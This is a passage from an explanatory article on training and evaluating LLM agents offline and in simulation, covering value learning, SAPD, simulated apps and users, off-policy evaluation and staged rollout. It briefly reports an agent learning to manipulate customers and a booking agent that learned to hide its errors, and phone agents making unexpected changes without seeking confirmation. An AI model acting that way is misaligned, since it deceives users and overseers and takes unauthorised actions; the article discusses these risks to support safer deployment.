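Park's essay *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) identifies this accumulation as the main obstacle to using such methods on long tasks, roughly those with more than 100 meaningful decisions. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) describes the supporting experiments, in which simulated robots had to move objects, solve puzzles or cross mazes, sometimes over more than 1,000 steps. The researchers gave four standard offline algorithms up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data and made sure it covered what the tasks required. None of the algorithms solved all the tasks, and performance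 often levelled off far below the optimum, even with larger models, longer training and different settings.

Only shortening the chain of updates helped consistently. One way is to add up the actual rewards of several steps before using an estimate. With ten steps at a time, a 100-step task needs a chain of ten updates instead of 100. Park's essay notes that such techniques reduce the problem by a constant factor but don't remove it. A later article, *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025), proposes a divide-and-conquer approach that replaces the step-by-step update. Repeatedly halving a 1,000-step task would reach single steps after about ten divisions.

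The robot results are indirect evidence about language agents, but the chain can be much longer for language agents. A run with 30 turns of 200 tokens has 6,000 steps if each token is an action, as in ILQL, but only 30 if each turn is one, as in ArCHer's value model. Zhou and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, their bound on the squared error in the advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times as large with token-level values as with turn-level values, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and turns of up to 64 tokens, this factor is 7.6.

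Value learning also takes more memory and time than imitation. ILQL trains with three networks, which are the imitation model, the value model and a slowly updated copy of the value model that supplies the targets. For a 32-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, the weights alone would take about 192 gigabytes, compared with 64 for plain imitation. On one of Zhou and colleagues' tasks, token-level ILQL took more than ten days to train, while filtered imitation took less than one. Some alternatives to ILQL are also difficult to tune. In Snell and colleagues' tests, changing the settings of a related method made its scores vary about four times as much as ILQL's.

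### The case for value learning

*Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an essay Levine wrote soon after ChatGPT's release, describes what value learning could offer if developers solved these problems. Levine, who co-wrote the ILQL and ArCHer papers, imagines a log of technical support conversations. In one, a friendly expert puts an angry customer in a good mood but then gives the wrong answer. Others show that customers in a good mood are more patient with complicated repairs. A value model could connect these patterns and teach an agent to calm the customer first and then work through the repair, even if no expert in the log had done both.

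The argument depends on the model recognising a customer's good mood however the customer expresses it. Levine expects language models to have learned this already, because moods help to predict what people write. Imitating only the successful conversations would miss the friendly expert's contribution, since that conversation failed. The reward could also come much later, such as a student's exam result after a series of tutoring sessions.

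Levine is cautious about whether this will work in practice. Much of what matters in a conversation is in people's heads, and a task may have only a handful of recorded dialogues, while existing methods had used tens of thousands. An agent that learns how people respond could also learn to manipulate them. If the reward is the customer's belief that the problem is solved, the most valuable action may be to encourage that belief, as in the experiments where a booking agent learned to hide its errors.

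By contrast, reinforcement learning for large language models relied mostly on on-policy methods such as PPO and GRPO by 2025, according to Park's essay. Researchers still use value learning for dialogue, where logs are common and live practice is slow. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) applies ILQL or a simpler value method to a mixture of real and artificial conversations. A small additional network learns how much weight to give each conversation, based on how well the resulting model does on real conversations held back for validation. This worked better than weighting all conversations equally, and the network sometimes gave good artificial conversations more weight than poor real ones.

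Verma and colleagues also show that such weighting reduces the effective amount of data. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the log is equivalent to $1/\sum_i w_i^2$ equally weighted conversations. Giving half the total weight to ten conversations out of 1,000 reduces the effective number to about 40. Filtering has the same effect in a more extreme form, because it gives most of the log no weight.

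### New responses to recorded histories

A developer can also take only the situations from the log and let the current model decide what to do in them. *SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method from the Chinese company Meituan, splits each recorded run into histories, one for each decision. The model being trained writes eight new responses to each history, but the system never runs the actions in them. Training is therefore online in that it samples new responses from the current model, but it uses no new human labels or live interaction.

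A larger teacher model provides the learning signal. For each token $y_k$ of a response, SAPD compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

$$d_k = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_k \mid \cdot) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_k \mid \cdot)$$

It adds up $d_k$ over the tokens of the action, leaving out the reasoning before it, and subtracts the average of these sums over the eight responses. The result is an advantage like GRPO's, but not divided by the standard deviation. If the teacher assigns "open the export file" a much higher probability than the student does, and the gap is smaller for the other proposals, training makes that response more likely.

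Comparing actions for the same history protects against some of the teacher's errors. On an unfamiliar history, the teacher might underrate every token by 0.5. If all eight actions are ten tokens long, each loses 5 points, and subtracting the average score removes the error. If one has 18 tokens and the others have ten, the long one ends up 3.5 points too low and the others 0.5 too high. Even with equal lengths, if the teacher scores a wrong action above the right one, the student will learn the same ranking.

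SAPD also uses the teacher's token-by-token signal directly, with a small weight, and two rules that need no environment. One rule penalises badly formatted responses and the other penalises repeating the previous action. With the teacher's signal alone, the model correctly answered 11.9% of questions that required searching. Adding only the rules raised this to 38.6%, and adding only the comparison between responses raised it to 38.3%.

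The student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the teachers were 3-billion-parameter models from the same family. Some teachers had been trained to imitate the log, and the others had been trained with GRPO in the environment. The tests used ALFWorld's household tasks, the search questions, and the simulated shop WebShop.

| Training of the 1.5B student | ALFWorld | Search questions | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
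| Imitation of the log | 90.6% | 37.0% | 51.6% |
| GRPO in the environment | 72.8% | 37.7% | 56.8% |
| SAPD, teacher trained by imitation | 96.6% | 38.8% | 59.4% |
| SAPD, teacher trained with GRPO | 69.3% | 41.3% | 53.4% |

When its teacher was trained by imitation, SAPD did better than both imitation and GRPO on all three tests, and neither teacher nor student needed the environment for training. The comparison with GRPO is not quite fair because SAPD used expert runs, while GRPO learned from the student's own attempts. Each evaluation on ALFWorld and WebShop covered only 128 episodes, so a result near 55% has a standard error of about four percentage points.

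On WebShop, the GRPO teacher solved more tasks than the imitation teacher (64.8% versus 59.7%), but its student did worse. Diao and colleagues suggest this happened because the GRPO teacher was less familiar with the recorded histories, which came from a different kind of agent. Using histories from the GRPO teacher's own runs raised its student's success to 70.8% on WebShop and 76.6% on ALFWorld, but collecting those runs required the environment.

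Online distillation uses the same kind of teacher as SAPD but has the student act in the environment. SAPD's training steps were 12.4 times faster than online distillation's on ALFWorld, 10.9 times faster on WebShop and 4.7 times faster on the search questions. Total training time fell by smaller factors on the two shorter tasks, 4.8 for WebShop and 2.3 for search. SAPD's students did better than those trained by online distillation on ALFWorld and WebShop and slightly worse on search.

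SAPD also preserved earlier skills better than imitation. The researchers trained a student on WebShop, then on ALFWorld, and finally on search. With SAPD, its success rate on WebShop went from 52.3% after the first stage to 50.8% after the last, compared with a drop from 51.6% to 2.3% with imitation. This would help a developer who receives a new log every few months, although one who still had the old logs could also mix them into the training.

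### Can single decisions teach recovery?

SAPD improves one decision at a time, but better individual decisions may not be the main benefit of multi-turn reinforcement learning. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* compared a model before and after GRPO training by giving both versions the same histories. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in the grid game Frozen Lake. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole runs rose while the average quality of single steps fell.

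The trained model's advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the decision, the trained model chose the better next action about two thirds of the time in both tasks. It completed 38.5% of the coding tasks when continuing from these errors, compared with 22.9% for the untrained model. It also did relatively better late in a run than early.

A model trained on a log of good runs gets little practice at recovering from mistakes. SAPD's WebShop log contained only successful runs, averaging 3.7 decisions each. The ALFWorld runs averaged about nine decisions, although the test allowed up to 50 steps. The student rarely sees what happens after it has bought the wrong item or searched the wrong room for ten turns. SAPD's good results on complete tasks show that a small model learning from expert runs doesn't always need this practice. They are weaker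 evidence about a coding agent that needs a hundred steps and will almost certainly make mistakes along the way.

The same study also gives a reason to train single decisions. With a quarter of the usual turns and eight attempts per task, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved 31.5% of coding tasks, while the untrained model solved 42.8%. An agent can't rely on fixing its mistakes later if it has little time or its actions are hard to undo. Accurate rewards for individual steps helped under tight limits in Frozen Lake, where the researchers could calculate the value of every move. On a set of tool-use tasks without exact step values, methods with more detailed feedback did no better than GRPO. A teacher's probabilities are also an inexact signal, so SAPD's gains may not carry over to such tasks.

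Developers can at least keep failed runs in the log, as AgentBrew does. Its weights let a model learn from a recovery without copying the mistake before it. SAPD could also use histories that contain errors, provided the teacher can respond to them correctly. But these would be errors made by the agents in the log. To practise recovering from its own errors, the student needs the environment, or a simulation of it, to produce the results of its wrong actions.

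## Simulated environments and tests on logged data before deployment

In a copy of the environment, an agent can observe the results of its wrong actions without affecting anyone's real files or accounts. This training is online in that the agent produces new samples and the copy responds to its actions, but it needs no new human labels. It is useful only if the copy responds much as the real environment would, and a computer is easier to simulate accurately than the person using it.

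### Copying the computer

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training environments built from the company's own product. Each attempt at a coding task runs in a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with development tools and a browser. The same platform runs Cursor's cloud agents for customers. Each cluster manages hundreds of thousands of these machines and can start more than 500 a second. The platform can also copy a machine in the middle of an attempt, including its files and memory, so the attempt can resume after a crash instead of starting over.

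The agent trains with tools that closely match those in Cursor's product. Some of them, such as a search that finds code by meaning, depend on Cursor's servers, so the company keeps a second copy of its server software for training. All internet traffic passes through a proxy that enforces limits on requests and removes sensitive headers. Cursor introduces a few differences deliberately. For example, it can make a tool stricter about its inputs in training than in production, to teach the model precision.

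Such a copy is faithful because it runs the same programs as the original, so a test that fails on a user's machine will usually fail in the copy for the same reason. Developers can't copy a user this way, so they have to model the user's replies, and Jackson and colleagues note that modeling always introduces some error.

Real work also depends more on the user than most benchmarks do. CursorBench, Cursor's test set, uses tasks from its engineers' sessions, and the median task description is 390 characters long. Public coding benchmarks have medians between 1,185 and 3,055 characters, even though the code changes they require are less than a tenth as large. When a request is short, the agent has to work out what the person meant, and it can't learn from a copied repository whether, for example, the monthly report should include the last day.

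### Copying other companies' applications

A developer usually can't copy the servers behind another company's app, so *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds only what a phone agent sees and touches. Its 28 simulated apps run in a web browser and keep all their changeable data in a structured form that a program can read, reset or duplicate. Developers can therefore check results exactly and start every attempt in a GRPO group from the same state. Each simulated phone needs about 400 megabytes of memory and starts in three seconds.

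The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model in the simulator for ten updates of 96 attempts each. They then compared the trained and untrained versions on 59 tasks, both in the simulator and on a real phone.

| Where the model was tested | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated phone | 33.9% | 76.7% | 42.8 points |
| Real phone | 32.2% | 72.9% | 40.7 points |

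About 95% of the gain carried over to the real phone, although one task more or less would change that figure by four points. The 59 tasks were also a favourable selection, because at least one version of the model had passed each of them at least twice in four simulated attempts. On the full set of 256 test tasks, the gain in the simulator was only 12.8 points. Both versions also failed on the real phone at all 15 tasks tried from the 189 that neither could reliably do. That fits the simulator's results, but 15 failures in a row are also compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%.

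Wu and colleagues left out eight further tasks because these involved irreversible actions or account details that the team couldn't reproduce. The agent can practise such actions safely in the simulator, but the experiment gives no evidence that this practice helps outside it. The simulator omits fraud checks, slow connections and changes that a company makes on its servers. Developers can add some of these disturbances. For example, *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of generated websites, inserts network delays, as well as pop-ups and cookie notices.

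Training in more general simulations may transfer less well. Lyu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with online reinforcement learning in synthetic environments. It then completed 10.3% of tasks in real applications, compared with 8.7% before this training.

### Simulated users are too helpful

Developers usually simulate a user by giving a language model a goal and some personal details. To see how well this works, Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customers in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark (*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, 2026). The people and 31 simulators dealt with the same agent on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks.

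The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones. The table compares people's messages with those of one simulator, GPT-4o.

| Share of messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Were short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Were polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Tried a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

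Simulators also tended to give names, order numbers and dates at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. An agent trained with these simulators would get little practice asking for missing details. Better instructions may not be enough to fix this. When Zhou and colleagues gave one simulator more information about how people behave, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

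People and the benchmark's automatic check often disagreed about success. People rated 71% of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither judgment is fully reliable, because the benchmark has known errors and customers can't see the company's database.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the simulator could move the same agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria try 18 shopping tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent always failed with a simulated user to tasks it always completed. The tasks were chosen so that the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With American participants, it was 45%.

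This difference is small because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel. Tasks that never succeeded in simulation succeeded 31% of the time with American participants, while tasks with a simulated success rate of 60% succeeded only 39% of the time. Chance explains some of the first gap, because each task had only five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail all five about a third of the time.

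The simulator also represented some groups worse than others. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulator's average error across difficulty levels was 12 points for the first group and 20 for the second. A developer who tests only with a simulator would miss this difference.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and difficulty level. If the agents rank differently in the human tests, the simulated result is not a sound basis for a release.

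### When a language model plays the environment

A language model can also stand in for the software. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o4-mini simulated a set of office applications. It used descriptions of the tools, an example run and the history so far to generate each tool's output, and at the end it judged whether the agent had succeeded.

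The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO in this simulator and compared it with the same model trained in the real applications. They ran the final test of both models in the real applications.

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of simulated runs | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then GRPO in the real applications | 60.8% | 28.6% |
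| Or GRPO in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues attribute the simulator's lead to better error messages. When the agent scheduled a meeting badly, the real software returned a fixed failure message, while o4-mini generated one specifying that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Training in an inaccurate simulator can therefore work better than training in the real software. But the lead is small, at two or three tasks in each column, if the test had about 50 tasks of each kind, judging by the percentages.

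The main danger is that the simulator returns a reply that looks right while its underlying data are wrong. Suppose an agent books the last seat on a flight, and the simulator confirms the booking but doesn't remove the seat from its data. The seat will appear again in the next search, and the agent may learn a plan that fails on the real site.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the complete state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's program code, and tested whether they could predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The models got the data right at least 99% of the time when nothing should change, but only 10% to 23% of the time when something should. If errors were independent, even a model that was right 23% of the time would keep the data correct through three such actions in only about 1% of runs ($0.23^3$).

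Errors in the data often didn't show in the replies. On calls that required at least three changes, four of the models wrote exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the cases where they got the data wrong. The test was strict, since one wrong field counted as a failure and some fields held clock times that no model could predict. The models also ran without extended reasoning, so newer models that reason before answering may do better.

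A developer can reduce the problem by keeping the data in ordinary code, as MobileGym does. Wu and colleagues used language models to help write their simulated apps, but once the code is written, the same action always changes the data in the same way. A language model can then write any free text that is needed, such as a customer's replies.

### Judging a policy by another policy's logs

Before letting a new policy act at all, a developer can try to estimate its results from the logs of an old one. This is called off-policy evaluation. It is offline in all three senses if the logs already contain the outcomes. Importance weighting, which also corrects for old samples in training, gives the basic estimate:

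$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)$$

Here $R(\tau_i)$ is the result of logged run $i$, and $\rho(\tau_i)$ is its importance ratio between the new policy $\pi$ and the old one.

Suppose a company has 10,000 logs of 20 turns each. The new policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same situation, and at each turn there is an 80% chance that the old policy took that action too. The number of logs that match the new policy from beginning to end is about

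$$10{,}000 \times 0.8^{20} \approx 115.$$

The other 9,885 get a weight of zero, because each contains at least one action the new policy would never take. Each matching log gets a weight of $1/0.8^{20} \approx 87$. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, so here the estimate is the success rate among the 115 logs. If that rate is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about nine points either way, which is too wide to detect a typical improvement between versions.

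With five turns, about 3,280 logs would match. With 50 turns, there would probably be none.

However, people need to judge only the matching logs. At ten minutes each, 115 logs take about 19 hours, compared with 1,667 hours for all 10,000.

Real logs are harder to use than this. Two policies rarely write exactly the same text, so the developer has to match tool calls or work with the probabilities of whole messages. Those probabilities may be missing from the log. Estimating them afterwards can take a lot of computing and introduce errors, according to *OTROPE* (2026), which proposes a method that doesn't need them.

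Logs can also mislead because of how the company assigned the work. If staff gave their hardest tickets to one model, its success rate will look low even if it is the better model. The usual estimators assume that the logs record everything that affected both the choice of model and the outcome. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) studies logs that break this assumption and concludes that choosing between families of models for deployment would still require a live randomised trial.

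### Lower variance, more bias

To compute a learned value estimate, the developer uses all the logs to train a model $\hat Q(s,a)$ that predicts the final result of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following the new policy afterwards. The developer then averages the model's predictions for the new policy's actions at the start of each task. The estimate has much lower variance because no single log gets a huge weight. But it can be biased when the new policy does things that are rare in the logs, and collecting more logs of the same kind may not reduce the bias.

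Doubly robust estimators start from the learned values and use importance weights to correct them. For a single decision, the formula is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat Q\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big) + \rho_i\big(r_i - \hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi(s_i)$ is the new policy's action and $r_i$ is the logged result. Suppose the value model always predicts a 70% chance of success, but the new policy's true rate is 60%. In the 80% of logs that match, the result is on average 0.1 below the prediction, and each has a weight of $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The correction is $0.8 \times 1.25 \times (-0.1) = -0.1$, which brings the estimate down to 60%.

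The name means that the average is right if either the values or the weights are right. If the values are accurate, the differences in the second term average to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the average. The variance is lower than with weighting alone because the weights multiply only the value model's errors, not the full results.

Over many turns, however, each turn can be corrected only with logs that match on that turn and every earlier one. In the earlier example, that leaves about 8,000 logs for the first turn, 1,070 for the tenth and 115 for the last. Doubly robust estimates of long runs therefore either rely mostly on the value model in the later turns or become noisy again.

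*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on question answering, shopping, science and household tasks. In most comparisons, each method ranked five versions of an agent, ranging from one that always followed its policy to one that acted entirely at random. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and real rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and −1 is the reverse order.

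| Method | Average of six comparisons | Worst comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | −0.61 | −0.90 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Learned values (fitted Q) | +0.10 | −0.21 |
| Weighted importance sampling | +0.48 | 0.00 |
| Learned simulator | +0.82 | +0.67 |

The importance weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so one run could outweigh all the others combined. Even the +0.48 for weighted importance sampling is too high, because part of it came from ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent.

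The researchers' own method performed best. It trains a simulator on the logs and lets the new agent act in it. The simulator produces a compact numerical version of each observation all at once, instead of writing it word by word, which avoids one source of accumulating errors.

This is encouraging, but ranking an agent above versions of itself that act partly at random is far easier than choosing between two good checkpoints. A correct ranking also doesn't show how often an agent succeeds. Liu and colleagues suggest using the simulator to shortlist candidates, then doing a few real runs with the best or most closely matched ones.

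### From test tasks to real users

A cautious release exposes the new policy to more of the real world at each step.

| Step | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | Lost skills and known bad habits | Behaviour that no test measures |
| Sandbox runs | Side effects, unsafe actions, poor responses to faults | Real users' reactions and anything the copy omits |
| Small A/B test | Changes in real users' behaviour and results | Rare or slow harm, and mistakes users don't notice |
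| Rollback rule | A monitored measure crossing its limit | Anything outside the monitored measures |

**Held-out tasks** must be absent from the training data, but tasks in public benchmarks often aren't. Cursor cites OpenAI's decision to stop reporting one version of SWE-bench after finding that leading models could reproduce its solutions from memory. Cursor's own tests run on a fixed copy of its production software. Besides coding ability, they cover ambiguous requests, interruptions and questions that the agent should answer without editing anything. Even a good test set misses small changes. With 256 tasks and one attempt at each, the standard error is about three points, so a two-point drop could easily be due to chance.

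Sandbox runs should record everything the agent changed, not just whether it finished. Wu and colleagues compared the full state of the simulated phone before and after each task, and found unexpected changes in 4.7% to 14.5% of episodes, depending on the agent. More capable agents didn't always make fewer unexpected changes. Of the nine tested, the second-best had the lowest rate and the third-best had the highest. None of the agents showed any sign of refusing when asked to make payments or delete accounts, so developers have to test separately whether an agent asks for confirmation.

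Showing that a harmful action is rare takes many runs. To be 95% confident that it happens less than once in 10,000 runs, the developer needs about 30,000 runs in which it never happens. At 461 seconds per run, as in the earlier sandbox example, 100 parallel sandboxes could finish them in about 38 hours. The result applies only to the kinds of tasks and users that the sandbox includes.

**A small A/B test** gives the new version to a random share of users. Random assignment keeps hard tickets from going disproportionately to one model, and the small share limits the damage but makes rare failures easy to miss. If the agent does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a test with 5,000 tasks has only a 39% chance of including even one case. After a full release with 100,000 tasks a day, the same agent would cause about ten a day. The developer should also compare results across groups of users,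 since an average can hide a gap like the one between dialects, but this requires enough users in each group.

**A rollback rule** is a condition, set before the test, for restoring the old version. For example, the developer might switch back after one confirmed unauthorised payment, or if the share of edits that users keep falls by more than two percentage points. Setting the rule in advance makes it harder to dismiss a bad result when users seem pleased. If the developer checks the results every day, the statistical threshold has to be stricter, because each check is another chance of a false alarm.

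The developer has to keep the test running and the old version ready to run until slower signals, such as cancellations, have arrived. Switching back to the old version doesn't recover money or messages the agent has already sent. In the first release, the developer can therefore let the agent take reversible actions by itself and require a person's approval for payments and emails.
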